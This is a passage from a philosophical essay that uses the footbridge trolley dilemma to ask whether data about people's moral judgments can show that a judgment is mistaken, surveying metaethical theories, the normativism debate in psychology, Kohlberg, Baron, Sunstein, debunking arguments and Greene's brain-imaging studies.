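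Defenders of ideal-observer theories can reply that the conditions on the observer come from conceptual analysis. Firth offered his formula as an account of what moral words mean. Competent speakers do discount a moral judgment when they learn that the person who made it had the facts wrong or had something to gain. Someone who says the push is wrong only because the man on the bridge is his friend may not be making a moral judgment. On this reply, a theorist who requires impartiality is describing the concept of morality, not taking sides on a moral question.

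The reply works for a minimal kind of impartiality, but people who would push and people who would not can both meet that requirement, and both use the word "wrong" competently. If the meaning of "wrong" settled which kind of impartial observer to consult, one side of the dispute over Frank would be misusing the word, which is hard to believe. Theorists can give the observer further traits, as Campbell (2018) does with benevolence in *The Benevolent Ideal Observer Theory*, but they must justify each one. Kawall accepts that a version with a virtuous observer would require an independent account of the virtues.

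According to Sobel, Enoch concedes that theorists are better placed if they openly propose to revise our ordinary understanding of value. They then don't have to claim that their conditions are already part of its meaning. But they must still explain why we should adopt their revision rather than another, so the normative choice remains.

### Frank's own values

Constructivists hold that facts about what we believe, desire or choose determine whether our judgments about what we ought to do are correct, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* explains. Sharon Street defends a Humean version, in which the standard depends on the individual. By her definition, quoted in Guardo's *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality*, for a person to have a reason to do something is for the judgment that they have this reason to withstand scrutiny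 from the standpoint of their other judgments about reasons.

Suppose that Frank refuses to push the man off the footbridge, but would refuse only when he had to use his hands. He would drop the man through a trapdoor, and he sincerely believes that physical contact makes no moral difference. His judgment that he has a reason not to push would then conflict with his own view of what matters. Greene, discussing the same contrast, had to add the premise that personal force is morally irrelevant. On Street's theory, Frank supplies this premise himself, so researchers could show that he was mistaken by describing the rest of what he values. Other people's opinions about the footbridge would matter only if Frank cared about them.

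When two of Frank's judgments conflict, however, the conflict alone does not show which he should give up. He could keep his aversion to pushing and decide that contact matters after all. A constructivist might say that he should keep the judgment he holds more deeply, and which one that is would again be a psychological fact, but a person's deepest commitments can include prejudices. Schwartz and Velasco (2018) try to make the theory more exact by explaining the truth of "ought" claims in terms of what follows from a person's practical commitments. In ordinary logic, inconsistent premises imply every conclusion, so this kind of account also needs a way to resolve conflicts before it can yield useful conclusions.

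Street accepts that people who start from different values can have different reasons. If Frank cared only about his own amusement and his values were consistent, he might have no reason to spare the man. Christine Korsgaard, a Kantian constructivist, denies this. She argues that anyone who reasons about what to do is already committed to Kant's categorical imperative, from which specific duties follow. Researchers could fully describe Frank's values and still not know whether Street or Korsgaard is right, because the dispute is about what reasoning commits a person to.

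### Moral facts in nature and beyond it

Naturalist realists hold that moral facts are natural facts, some of which have little to do with anyone's verdict on Frank. Peter Railton, in *Moral Realism* (1986), identifies what is right with what would be rational from a social point of view that counts everyone's interests equally. By a person's interests he means roughly what they would want for themselves if they had full and vivid information. On this view, pushing is wrong if it serves the interests of the people affected worse than refraining would. The relevant data include the five lives saved, the one lost, and perhaps the fear people would feel on footbridges if such acts became common. The opinions recorded in surveys would matter mainly as evidence of what distresses people. Complete data on those interests would settle whether pushing is wrong, but only for someone who already accepts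 that rightness depends on interests counted equally, which opponents of the push often reject.

Richard Boyd, in *How to Be a Moral Realist* (1988), holds that a moral word refers to the property that causally regulates its use over time. Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons objected with a thought experiment called Moral Twin Earth. Applied to Frank, it might involve one country where the number of deaths regulates the use of "wrong" and another where respect for persons does. Boyd's theory seems to imply that the two populations mean different things by "wrong" and so do not contradict each other about the push. Yet they plainly seem to disagree. If they do, we cannot learn from how each population came to use the word what would make a judgment about Frank correct.

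Frank Jackson, in *From Metaphysics to Ethics* (1998), gives popular opinion a larger role. He thinks moral words get their meaning from folk morality, the network of principles and verdicts that ordinary people share. On his view, wrongness is whatever property plays the right role in mature folk morality, the form our present views would take after debate and critical reflection. Folk morality now includes most people's rejection of the push. It also includes the belief that personal force is irrelevant, if Greene is right that nearly everyone holds it. The difficulty about ideal conditions therefore arises here too, because an evaluator would need to know how reflection would resolve the tension between them and what counts as critical reflection rather than a change of fashion.

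Non-naturalist realists deny that an act's wrongness is identical to any natural fact. Enoch defends this view in *Taking Morality Seriously* (2011) and argues that some moral truths do not depend on anyone's actual or ideal responses. On this view, "Pushing is wrong" is correct if pushing is wrong, whatever people would think of it. Complete data on people's judgments would not include the fact that pushing is wrong, although they could be evidence for it, as a thermometer reading is evidence of temperature.

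We trust thermometers because we can check them against other instruments and we understand how heat affects them. To trust the footbridge verdicts in the same way, an evaluator would need a reason to think that people's judgments respond to moral truth. Research can show that these judgments respond to personal force, but whether that makes them reliable depends on whether personal force matters morally, which is part of what the evaluator wanted to know.

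### Expressivism and error theory

Expressivists deny that moral judgments describe facts. Simon Blackburn takes them to express attitudes, and Allan Gibbard takes them to express plans about what to do. This differs from the view that "pushing is wrong" means "I disapprove of pushing", a statement that is true whenever the speaker disapproves. Blackburn calls his position quasi-realism because he tries to explain why people who express attitudes can still speak of moral truth and error.

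On his account, an evaluator who calls the judgment "pushing is wrong" correct is taking the same moral position herself. She could have complete data on people's attitudes without taking that position, though the data could influence whether she does. If she disapproves of letting physical contact affect life-and-death decisions, that disapproval serves as the bridge principle, and she will trust people's rejection of the push less once she learns that contact helps to explain it.

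Error theorists agree with realists that moral judgments are attempts to state facts, but think there are no such facts. J. L. Mackie, in *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977), argued that ordinary moral judgments presuppose objective values that would guide anyone who knew of them, and that no such values exist. *Ethics Without Errors* examines a universal error theory, on which every moral proposition is false or lacks a truth value. If this theory is correct, the respondents who call the push wrong are mistaken, and so are those who think morality permits it.

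An error theorist therefore needs no data on the footbridge to conclude that the judgments are mistaken, and apparently no moral principle either. This seems to be a narrow exception to the claim that findings of error require a normative premise. "Nothing is wrong" would count as normative on Russell's test, because it is false under some moral standards. Even if we treat it as purely metaphysical, it does not come from research on how people judge. It also counts against all moral judgments equally, so an evaluator cannot use it to decide whose answer about Frank is better.

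Mackie used descriptive evidence to support error theory. He thought that differences in how people live explain the variation in moral codes better than the idea that some societies perceive objective values poorly. Evidence about how people would judge under ideal conditions could also matter. Smith points out that a dispositional theorist may also be an error theorist, if they believe the dispositional analysis is correct but nothing satisfies it. For example, if an act is wrong only when every ideal observer would condemn it, and ideal observers would never agree on anything, then no act is wrong.

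| Theory | "Pushing is wrong" is correct if | Data that bear on it | What the data leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relativism (Harman) | The relevant agreement forbids it | What Frank and his group accept, and what they retract | Whose standards to grade by |
| Ideal observer (Firth) | Every ideal observer would disapprove | How verdicts change with information and vivid imagination | Which conditions are ideal |
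| Dispositional theory (Lewis) | It conflicts with what we would value under ideal conditions, given a suitable theory of rightness | What people value when they imagine the options well | Who "we" are, and how rightness depends on value |
| Humean constructivism (Street) | Frank's own values give him decisive reason not to push | Everything else that Frank values | How to resolve conflicts among his values |
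| Naturalist realism (Railton, Boyd, Jackson) | Pushing has the natural property that is wrongness | Interests, the history of moral words, or folk morality, depending on the version | Which natural property is wrongness |
| Non-naturalist realism (Enoch) | Pushing is wrong, whatever anyone would think | Verdicts, if people are reliable judges | Whether people are reliable judges |
| Expressivism (Blackburn, Gibbard) | Pushing is wrong, which one says by taking a moral position | Facts that affect whether to share the attitude | The position itself |
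| Error theory (Mackie) | Never | What moral talk presupposes, and why codes vary | Whether objective values exist |

### Facts about people and answers to a survey

A standard can consist entirely of facts about people that they cannot report. Which ice cream a person would like best is a fact about her, but she may name the wrong flavour if she has never tried that one. A researcher who accepted Lewis's theory would want to know how people respond once they have imagined each death properly, while one who accepted Street's would study everything that Frank cares about. Both would be doing descriptive work, but neither could use the survey figures instead, because those record what visitors to a website thought after reading a short story.

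Both researchers would also rely on a theory that did not come from their data. If the theory is true, they have discovered the standard rather than chosen it, and the second premise of the argument from standards is wrong as stated. But they still need the theory as a premise. That premise may be moral, as Pigden would hold, or metaphysical, but either way it is not a finding about who rejects the push or why.

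Data about moral judgments do not by themselves show which of these theories is true, because a defender of any of them could accept every figure from the footbridge experiments. Part of their disagreement comes from a puzzle set out by Smith. It seems that moral judgments express beliefs, that anyone who makes one has some motivation to act on it, and that motivation requires desire. But believing something does not seem to guarantee any particular desire. Expressivists deny that moral judgments express beliefs. Railton denies the necessary link with motivation. Dispositional theorists try to keep all three claims by analysing moral beliefs as beliefs about what we would desire under suitable conditions.

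Smith restates the second claim so that a person who judges an act desirable either has some motivation to do it or is irrational. Someone who sincerely judges the push wrong but feels no reluctance to do it would therefore refute the claim only if they were also rational. To establish that, psychologists would need a standard of rationality.

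## How psychologists decide what counts as a moral error

Psychologists who study reasoning often check whether people's inferences follow the rules of logic, or whether their guesses fit the laws of probability, and call departures from these rules errors or biases. Some psychologists and legal scholars also describe some moral judgments as errors or biases. A moral judgment can be an error only by some standard of correctness, so it matters where these researchers get their standard and whether they state it.

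### Two kinds of normativism

Elqayam and Evans (2011), in *Subtracting "ought" from "is"*, call the practice of grading thought "normativism" and divide it into two claims. Empirical normativism holds that human thinking reflects a formal system, such as classical logic or probability theory. Prescriptive normativism holds that the same system is the proper measure of rational thinking and that people ought to conform to it.

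Experiments can refute the empirical claim that people reason logically but not the prescriptive claim that they should, because people may fail to reason as they should. Peter Wason, who devised the four-card reasoning task, set out to attack the idea that people naturally reason logically. He seems never to have doubted that they should, so when most participants chose the wrong cards, he concluded that they were irrational.

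Elqayam and Evans object to normativism because of the kind of "ought" it contains. "Poverty should not exist" uses an evaluative ought, which expresses a judgment that something is good or bad. "You must take the second exit from the roundabout" uses a directive ought, which is an instruction for reaching a destination. Facts about the roads can show that this instruction is mistaken, but it applies only to a driver who wants to reach that destination.

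Both senses of "ought" apply to the footbridge case. If Frank's only goal is to minimize deaths, then he ought to push in the directive sense. This follows from the facts of the story, and even someone who thinks the push is murder can agree. Whether that ought to be his only goal is an evaluative question. Most people who say that Frank ought not to push mean it in the evaluative sense, since they would still say it if they learned that he wanted to push.

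### The arbitration problem

A psychologist who grades answers needs to know which normative system is right for the task. This is easy in a memory experiment, because a word either was or was not on the list participants saw. In most research on reasoning, several systems compete, and Elqayam and Evans call the difficulty of choosing between them the arbitration problem.

The four-card task is their main example. Most participants fail it by the standard of classical logic, but Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater argued that participants choose the cards likely to be most informative about whether one letter or number depends on another, and that the popular choices are rational by this measure. Keith Stanovich and Richard West, in their earlier work, defended the logical answer on the grounds that people of higher cognitive ability were more likely to give it.

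Both teams supported a norm with facts about behaviour. Oaksford and Chater relied on what most people do, and Stanovich and West on what an able minority does. More data on who picks which cards would help show how people choose them, but not whether the majority or the minority understands the task correctly. Elqayam and Evans conclude that evidence can help researchers choose between descriptive theories but not between rival norms. They also report that Stanovich and West have since given up choosing norms this way.

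Some tasks have no established standard. In one kind of puzzle, every inhabitant of an island is either a knight, who tells the truth, or a knave, who lies. Most participants say they cannot classify a speaker who announces, "I am a knave, and snow is black." Whether this answer is a mistake depends on how one treats paradoxical statements, and logicians have developed many systems for doing so.

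The footbridge case is more like this puzzle than like a memory test. Consequentialists and their opponents have both worked out systems of moral principles, and neither side can claim to be the default. A psychologist could try to settle the dispute by finding out which verdict people with higher test scores prefer, but that would help only if we had reason to think that whatever the tests measure makes people better judges of when killing is permissible.

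### The case for descriptivism

Elqayam and Evans defend descriptivism, the view that research on thinking should explain what people do without evaluating it. They take linguistics as their model. "I don't know nothing" breaks a rule that schoolteachers enforce, but it follows the grammar of African American Vernacular English. A linguist describing that grammar has to include double negation but doesn't need to decide whether it is good English. The linguist's description is a competence theory, an account of the abstract knowledge behind people's speech. Elqayam and Evans think psychologists can give similar accounts of reasoning.

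Elqayam and Evans argue, in part, that grading answers damages research. When psychologists sort answers into right and wrong, they often stop looking at differences among the wrong ones. Evans and his colleagues once gave people problems that required combining the general frequency of a condition with the result of a test for it. Some participants repeated the general frequency, some gave the test's rate of false positives, and others subtracted that rate from one. Elqayam and Evans say the large literature on such problems has almost entirely ignored these differences.

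A similar loss would follow if researchers scored pushing as the correct answer in the footbridge dilemma. They would group people who refuse to use a man as a means with people who merely recoil from touching him. They would also count a respondent as correct if he approved of the push because he disliked large men.

Elqayam and Evans still see a place for evaluation. Therapists have helped problem gamblers by teaching them probability theory, which required a view about which beliefs and habits were harmful. The therapists held that view before they began their research. A psychologist who only wants to explain why people gamble doesn't need such a view.

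The argument about damage to research is weaker than the argument about arbitration, because the arbitration problem arises even when researchers are careful. A careful researcher can avoid the damage by grading answers and also recording exactly what people said. Fuller and Samuels (2011), in *Overselling the case against normativism*, add that researchers who stopped treating logic as a norm could still wrongly assume that it describes how people think, and would then misread the data in much the same way.

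### Whether psychologists can do without norms

Girotto (2011), in *Undisputed norms and normal errors in human thinking*, replies that some tasks have one right answer. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman gave people a list of 19 men's names and 20 women's names. The men were more famous, and respondents judged that the list contained more men than women. Anyone can confirm that they were wrong by counting the names, without having to choose between rival norms.

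The example shows that descriptive research can sometimes establish error without a controversial premise. This was possible because the judgment was about a number, and the researchers could count the names. Someone who gets every number in Frank's story right and still forbids the push has not made that kind of mistake, and researchers have no list to check the verdict against. Elqayam and Evans had already accepted that some tasks have a single undisputed norm.

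Girotto also asks how psychologists without a norm could say that children's thinking improves. Elqayam and Evans answer that researchers can observe what children do at different ages, for instance that older children recall longer lists of words. Their example relies on a standard of accuracy, because a child recalls a word only if it was on the list, but that standard does not tell us whether a longer memory is a good thing. Researchers can likewise report that children stop citing punishment and begin to cite fairness when they explain why stealing is wrong. To call this change progress, researchers have to assume that fairness is the better reason.

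Hahn (2011), in *Why rational norms are indispensable*, argues that norms help psychologists interpret people's answers. When someone says something odd, we usually look for a reading on which it makes sense, and she thinks psychologists should do the same with surprising answers. People who seem to fail a logic problem may have understood it as a question about probability. A researcher who knows probability theory can test this by changing the numbers and seeing whether the answers change as the theory predicts.

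This is good advice for moral research too. A psychologist who knows the principle of double effect will think to compare a death that is a means to an end with one that is a side effect. But a researcher can use a principle to predict verdicts without endorsing it, just as an atheist can use canon law to predict how a bishop will rule. Hahn accepts something close to this when she says that choosing a framework for interpreting behaviour is not an inference about whether the framework is normative, and that logic and probability theory have their own justifications. So her defence of norms does not support the idea that data can justify norms.

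Gold, Colman and Pulford (2011) give the reply most relevant to ethics in *Normative theory in decision making and moral reasoning*. They argue that psychologists can hardly study moral reasoning without normative considerations, because evaluative questions are its essence. They illustrate this with the trolley and footbridge cases.

The subject matter of moral reasoning research is normative, since researchers study people asking what they ought to do, but this does not mean the study has to answer that question. Elqayam and Evans argue that a psychologist can describe how people arrive at judgments of right and wrong, including the norms they try to follow, but that such a description cannot justify those norms. Similarly, an anthropologist's record of a tribe's marriage rules does not justify the rules.

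A deeper objection is that researchers need norms even to identify what they are studying. Foss (2011), in *Just the facts, and only the facts, about human rationality?*, argues that intelligence is a competence, and that we recognise a competence only by seeing that it does the organism some good. Elqayam and Evans use "competence" in the linguists' sense, which implies no praise, so their theory does not obviously need Foss's premise. Researchers must still decide which questionnaire answers count as moral judgments and which are jokes or expressions of disgust. That decision may involve values, as the use of words like "cruel" does, but it would not show whether Frank may push.

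### Reflective equilibrium

In *Competence, reflective equilibrium, and dual-system theories*, Buckwalter and Stich (2011) support descriptivism but think that its defenders have underestimated a respectable way of deriving norms from people's judgments. Nelson Goodman proposed this method for logic. He thought that we justify a general rule by showing that it agrees with the particular inferences we accept, and justify an inference by showing that it agrees with the rules. When a rule and an inference conflict, we give up whichever we are less willing to keep. John Rawls adopted the method for ethics in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and called its end point reflective equilibrium.

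Suppose a woman judges that Denise may divert the train but that it is wrong for Frank to push. She first tries the principle that one may always do whatever leaves the fewest people dead. It fits her verdict on Denise but not her verdict on Frank, so she tries another that fits both, that nobody may use one person's death as a means of saving others. Then she hears about a bystander who can throw a switch and send the train into a man whose body will slow it. She approves, although her principle forbids it, so she must either change her mind about the bystander or revise the principle. She is in equilibrium when her principles and verdicts agree and she is content to keep them after considering the alternatives.

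Rawls started from considered judgments. He excluded those that people make with little confidence, when they are upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain from the answer. A quick response to an online survey may not count as a considered judgment.

Buckwalter and Stich point out that many philosophers would accept the inference from "This set of rules is in reflective equilibrium" to "This set of rules is justified." This seems to be a step from "is" to "ought", since the premise is about what someone would accept on reflection, but whether it is one depends on who makes the inference.

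The woman reasons from the claim that Frank may not push, rather than from the fact that she believes it. That claim is already normative, so she doesn't derive a norm from facts alone. A psychologist who observes her has only the descriptive claim that her principles and verdicts agree. To conclude that her principles are justified, the psychologist must add the bridge principle that considered judgments deserve some weight. The method presupposes this principle.

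A good argument for the presupposition is that nobody can assess a moral principle without relying on some moral judgment, and a person who trusted no moral judgments would have nothing to reason from. The same seems to be true of logic. This argument supports giving considered judgments some initial weight, but it does not show that whatever survives the process is correct. Two careful people might reach equilibrium with opposite verdicts on Frank, because one found it easier to give up the verdict and the other found it easier to give up the principle. Both might be justified, but at least one of them is mistaken unless relativism is true.

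Stephen Stich had earlier raised a more extreme version of this worry, that almost any set of rules could be in equilibrium for someone. Critics could answer that real people do not differ that much. Buckwalter and Stich think newer research weakens this answer. If people reason with two systems, and learn many of the more deliberate system's rules from their teachers and culture, people in different places may end up with different rules.

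Elqayam and Evans reply that reflective equilibrium itself bridges "is" and "ought", and that anyone who relies on it has to accept some relativism. They also doubt that norms should adapt to behaviour, and remark that a strict sect would not lift its ban on premarital sex on learning how often its young members broke it. But reflective equilibrium, as Goodman and Rawls meant it, takes account of what people think on reflection, not what they do, and young people who break the ban may still think it right. The charge of relativism is more serious. A defender can avoid it by treating equilibrium only as evidence of moral truth, but would then need a reason to think that reflection leads people towards the truth.

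### Kohlberg's higher stages

Kohlberg began his research in the late 1950s by presenting boys with hypothetical dilemmas. In the best known, a man named Heinz cannot afford a drug that could save his dying wife and must decide whether to steal it. Kohlberg was more interested in the boys' reasons than in whether they thought Heinz should steal the drug. He divided the development of moral reasoning into six stages, which he thought people go through in a fixed order. At the lowest stages, a boy might mention the risk of prison or what Heinz would gain. At the middle stages, he would appeal to what a good husband does or to the law. At the highest stages, he would appeal to rights that people would agree to protect or to universal principles.

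In 1971 he published an article called *From Is to Ought*, whose subtitle promised to explain how to commit the naturalistic fallacy and get away with it. His argument was less reckless than that. Crysdale (1987), in *From "Is" to "Ought"*, reports that he denied that "ought" statements could be derived from "is" statements, and asked only that psychologists and philosophers take account of each other's work. As she reconstructs it, his case for the later stages runs as follows:

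1. A judgment is moral to the extent that it has certain formal features. It must be prescriptive, which means that it says what ought to be done and does not merely report a custom or a wish, and it must be universalisable, which means that it applies to everyone in the same position.
2. Judgments have these features more fully at each later stage, and completely only at Stage 6.
3. So judgments at later stages are more adequate as moral judgments.

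He also claimed that only principles of justice, which settle conflicts by giving each person their due, could have these features fully.

Kohlberg stated his standard and defended it at length. But it comes from a philosophical tradition, and he acknowledged that he began his research with a conception of morality drawn from Western moral philosophers. His interviews could at most support step 2. If children everywhere developed in the opposite order, the argument would imply that their moral reasoning got worse.

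Kohlberg noticed this kind of mistake in other people. A teacher who let pupils settle questions of right and wrong by their own convictions told Kohlberg about always losing the discussion when they defended cheating. According to Crysdale, Kohlberg accused many social scientists of inferring from the fact that everyone has their own values that everyone ought to. He was right to object to that inference, and he needed step 1 to avoid making a similar one himself.

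The philosopher William Alston, whom Crysdale quotes, objected to the move from formal features to justice because a judgment based on a principle of racial destiny can be just as prescriptive as one based on justice. Crysdale adds that someone at a middle stage already makes judgments that apply to everyone in the social world as he understands it, and that his idea of who belongs to that world grows as he develops. Kohlberg fell back on the claim that nobody had proposed a satisfactory alternative to justice. Crysdale replies that Christian moral philosophers had long put love at the centre of ethics.

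Even readers who accept Kohlberg's standard cannot use it to reach a clear verdict on Frank. Kohlberg described a Stage 6 decision as one that would be acceptable to anyone involved who did not know which role they would have. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the six people at risk would have a five-in-six chance of being on the track, and so a strong reason to approve of the push. But his Stage 6 principles also included treating each person as an end and not as a means, which most readers would take to forbid the push.

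Kohlberg found so little evidence for Stage 6 that he dropped it from his empirical theory and kept it as an ideal. Crysdale notes that Kohlberg came to accept that data could complement his philosophical claims but could not prove them.

Someone who rejects Kohlberg's standard can keep the rest of his findings. Carol Gilligan argued in *In a Different Voice* (1982) that his scheme undervalued moral thinking about care and relationships. A person who agrees with her can still accept that some kinds of reasoning appear earlier than others. But if the scheme rates a woman's answer as less adequate because she asks what will happen to Heinz's marriage, that person can conclude only that she gave a kind of reason Kohlberg associated with earlier stages.

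### Baron and the bias towards omission

Jonathan Baron, a psychologist who studies decisions, has done as much as anyone to bring the language of bias into ethics. One example is omission bias, the tendency to prefer a harm from inaction to an equal or smaller harm from action. Ilana Ritov and Baron tested for it in *Reluctance to Vaccinate* (1990). They asked people to imagine that their child had a 10 in 10,000 chance of dying in a flu epidemic. A vaccine would prevent the flu but could itself kill some children, and participants stated the highest vaccine death rate they would accept.

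A parent who only wanted the child to live should have accepted any vaccine death rate below 10 in 10,000. Most participants gave a figure well below 9. Those who showed this reluctance gave an average limit of about 5 in 10,000, half the risk from the disease. A parent with that limit would refuse a vaccine that killed 7 children in 10,000, even though 3 more in every 10,000 would die without it.

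Terry Connolly and Jochen Reb later disputed whether such experiments had shown a general reluctance to vaccinate. Better experiments can settle that question about behaviour, but not whether the reluctance, where it exists, is a bias.

Baron states his standard openly in *Nonconsequentialist Decisions* (1994), where he argues that the best decision is the one with the best expected consequences for people's goals. He describes several common moral principles as departures from this standard. Elqayam and Evans regard his position as instrumental, and so his "ought" as directive, because he defines rational thinking as whatever kind best helps people achieve their goals. It would follow that a parent whose strongest wish was never to cause a child's death by their own act would make no mistake in refusing the vaccine. To call this parent irrational, Baron would have to make a claim about which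 goals parents ought to have.

Other philosophers hold that the difference between doing harm and allowing it matters in itself. Gold and colleagues contrast Warren Quinn, who used this difference to justify the usual verdict in the footbridge case, with psychologists who treat the same distinction as a bias. The two sides can agree about what people judge and even about why. Someone who sides with Quinn would consider "omission bias" a misleading name for sensitivity to a morally relevant difference.

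The vaccine is a poor case for Quinn's side, however. Opponents of consequentialism usually object to harming one person for the sake of others, and here the same child faces both risks. Many of them could accept that parents should choose whatever gives their child the better chance of survival. This small premise is enough to show that the reluctant parents are mistaken, without assuming consequentialism. But it doesn't show that people are mistaken about Frank, because the man on the bridge gains nothing from being pushed. Ritov and Baron found a similar reluctance when they asked participants to decide as policymakers for large numbers of children. That version falls between the two cases, since the vaccine might kill some children who would never have caught the flu.

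### Sunstein's moral heuristics

Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, extended this approach in *Moral Heuristics* (2005). A heuristic is a mental shortcut that usually works well but sometimes leads to mistakes. Tversky and Kahneman explained the error about the list of names by one such shortcut. People judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, and famous names come to mind easily. Sunstein proposed that people also use shortcuts in moral judgment, such as rules against betraying trust or tampering with nature, and that they apply these rules in cases where doing so causes harm.

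One of Sunstein's examples comes from experiments in which Jonathan Koehler and Andrew Gershoff asked people to choose between two cars that cost the same. In a serious accident, the driver of the first car had a 2% chance of being killed by the crash. The driver of the second had a 1% chance, plus a 1 in 10,000 chance of being killed by the air bag. Over two-thirds of participants chose the first car, despite its higher total risk. When the researchers compared risks of 2% and 1.01% without involving death caused by a safety device, people preferred the lower risk, so they had not misunderstood the numbers. Sunstein concluded that people dislike betrayal by a safety device so much that they accept almost twice the risk of death to avoid it.

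He knew that readers would ask by what standard this was a mistake, so he tried to choose one that few would reject. His standard, which he called weak consequentialism, judges actions and policies by their consequences but counts violations of rights among those consequences, so people need not be utilitarians to accept it. The air-bag case requires hardly any theory, because most buyers want to survive. Someone who thinks death by betrayal is worse than other deaths could still defend the choice, but they would have to think it far worse.

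The standard is less helpful with the footbridge. Sunstein suggested that people may reject the push because they apply a sensible rule against killing the innocent to a case so unusual that the rule is no longer reliable. But to call the rule a shortcut, he needs to say what it is a shortcut to. For the list of names, it is the number of men and women. For the footbridge, it might be the fewest deaths, and then the rule does go wrong. If the man has a right not to be killed, and violating that right counts heavily among the consequences, the rule may give the right answer. Someone who thinks that killing the innocent is wrong in itself will say that people are correctly applying a moral principle rather than using a shortcut.

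Several commentaries published with the article discuss this difficulty. John Mikhail objected that Sunstein had a theory of people's mistakes but no theory of their moral competence, meaning the system of principles behind their ordinary judgments. He also defended unusual cases, which researchers throughout the cognitive sciences use to uncover such systems. If he is right, the footbridge verdict may accurately reflect people's principles, but that would leave open whether the principles are correct.

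David Pizarro and Eric Uhlmann doubted that a standard of moral error helps psychologists understand moral judgment. They thought Sunstein's findings were valuable without one, and proposed assessing people by subjective rationality instead, meaning whether a judgment makes sense by the person's own standards. By this test, a buyer who chose the more dangerous car would be mistaken if she thought the source of the danger should make no difference, but if she thought it should, the test would give no reason to call her choice an error. This standard is easier to defend than Sunstein's because its moral premises come from the person under study, but for the same reason it cannot show that those premises are wrong.

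Peter Singer, a utilitarian, went further than Sunstein. Critics often reject utilitarianism because it conflicts with common intuitions, and Singer argued that this objection loses its force because heuristics produce many of these intuitions. He concluded that philosophers should not use reflective equilibrium to test moral theories. The speed and automaticity of the intuitions do not alone support his conclusion, since quick judgments can be right. If he counts the intuitions as errors because they conflict with utilitarianism, he assumes the theory he wants to defend. He needs a reason to distrust how people form these intuitions that does not depend on already knowing which are false.

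## Whether the causes of a judgment can show it is mistaken

Singer needed a way to cast doubt on common intuitions without already assuming utilitarianism. A debunking argument is meant to do this by showing that a judgment is unjustified because of the process that produced it. If such an argument worked in the footbridge case, an evaluator could discount the majority's verdict without first deciding whether Frank may push.

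### What a debunking argument can establish

Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, gives these arguments a common form:

1. Causal premise: process X explains why a person believes something.
2. Epistemic premise: X does not track the truth about that subject.
3. So the person's belief is unjustified.

A process tracks the truth if the beliefs it produces depend in the right way on what is true. Flipping a coin does not track the truth, so a woman who let a coin decide whether Frank may push would have no justification for her answer once she remembered how she had reached it. Kahane calls this kind of discovery an undermining defeater, which removes the support for a belief without supporting the opposite belief.

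If two people each settled a moral question by flipping a coin and got opposite answers, neither would be justified, but one of them might well be right. Similarly, a debunking argument can show that a person's belief is unjustified, but not that it is false. Kahane adds that both sides of a dispute may be open to debunking, in which case the argument favours neither.

A judgment's origin refutes it in this limited way only if the epistemic premise is true. Kahane's example is a speculation that Karl Marx's views on alienation came from a painful skin disease said to cause self-loathing. True beliefs have causes too, so a medical explanation of Marx's views would not by itself cast doubt on them. To think otherwise is to commit the genetic fallacy, which confuses the causes of a belief with the reasons for it.

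The causal premise must also exclude the possibility that a better process sustains the judgment. If Einstein had been a more gifted musician, he might never have taken up physics, but this does not count against relativity. Similarly, Marx's illness might only have prompted him to look for good reasons, which then sustained his view. The debunker has to rule this out, for instance by showing that the illness also made bad reasons look good to Marx.

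Debunking matters more in ethics than this caution might suggest, because moral reasoning often ends in an intuition that nothing further supports. If a man's only ground for the rule against using people is his reaction to Frank's case, he loses that ground when someone debunks the reaction. Kahane points out that appealing to Kant's categorical imperative instead would not help him if he had accepted the imperative only because it fitted the debunked reaction.

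The causes of a judgment can also affect how strongly agreement supports it. Most philosophers reject hedonism, the view that only pleasure makes a life go well, partly because of Robert Nozick's imaginary machine that gives its users whatever experiences they like. They think a life spent in the machine would lack something important. Kahane reports Tim Mulgan's observation that many undergraduates find the example unconvincing, and that few of those students become philosophers. The consensus may therefore partly reflect who stays in philosophy. An evaluator who took reference answers from philosophers would have to consider this, although it does not show that the philosophers are wrong.

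### The brain scans and what survived of them

The best-known attempt to debunk the footbridge verdict started with brain imaging. Greene, Sommerville and colleagues (2001), in *An fMRI investigation of emotional engagement in moral judgment*, scanned people while they judged moral dilemmas. Scans are too noisy to compare just two stories, so the team needed one set of dilemmas like the footbridge and another like the diverted trolley. They classed a dilemma as personal if the action would seriously injure a particular person or group and did not merely deflect an existing threat, and classed the rest as impersonal.

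Berker reports that in the first experiment, nine people responded to 14 personal dilemmas, 19 impersonal ones and 20 questions with no moral content. Nine others took part in the second, which used a revised set of 22 personal dilemmas. Participants had up to 46 seconds to read each one and press a button for "appropriate" or "inappropriate". Personal dilemmas produced more activity in brain regions that researchers associate with emotion, and impersonal dilemmas produced more in regions they associate with abstract reasoning. Participants took an average of 6.8 seconds to call a personal harm appropriate and 5.0 seconds to call one inappropriate.

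The team took the extra time as a sign that people who approve of a personal harm must first overcome an emotional reaction. This became evidence for Greene's dual-process theory. On that theory, automatic emotional responses drive characteristically deontological judgments, such as refusing to kill one person to save several, and controlled reasoning drives characteristically utilitarian ones.

The difference in response times turned out to be an artifact. McGuire, Langdon and colleagues (2009), in *A reanalysis of the personal/impersonal distinction in moral psychology research*, found that a few of the stories had produced the effect. Some of the personal dilemmas gave people little to think about. In one, an architect considers pushing his unpleasant boss off a building just to be rid of him. Almost everyone quickly rejected such acts, which lowered the average response time for "inappropriate"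 answers. Among stories with a real conflict, like the footbridge, approval took no longer than disapproval.

Greene (2009), in *Dual-Process Morality and the Personal/Impersonal Distinction*, accepted this result but argued that other evidence supported the theory better. In a 2008 experiment by his team, people judged difficult dilemmas while doing a second demanding mental task. The extra task slowed utilitarian judgments but not deontological ones. In another group's study, patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region involved in emotion, made about five times as many utilitarian judgments as other people.

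Other evidence counts against the theory. Berker notes that the second task did not make utilitarian judgments rarer, although the theory also predicts that it would. Activity in the posterior cingulate, a region associated with emotion, went with approval of personal harms rather than disapproval. The theory may well be right in some form, but a debunker who uses it is relying on a disputed hypothesis.

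### From "personal" harm to personal force

Greene also gave up the original definition of a personal dilemma. Frances Kamm had described a case in which a trolley threatens five people sitting on a giant revolving tray. Someone can push the tray to swing them out of danger, but the tray will crush a bystander. This harm is personal by the 2001 definition, yet Kamm thinks the push is permissible. So the definition does not separate the cases people tend to condemn from the ones they accept.

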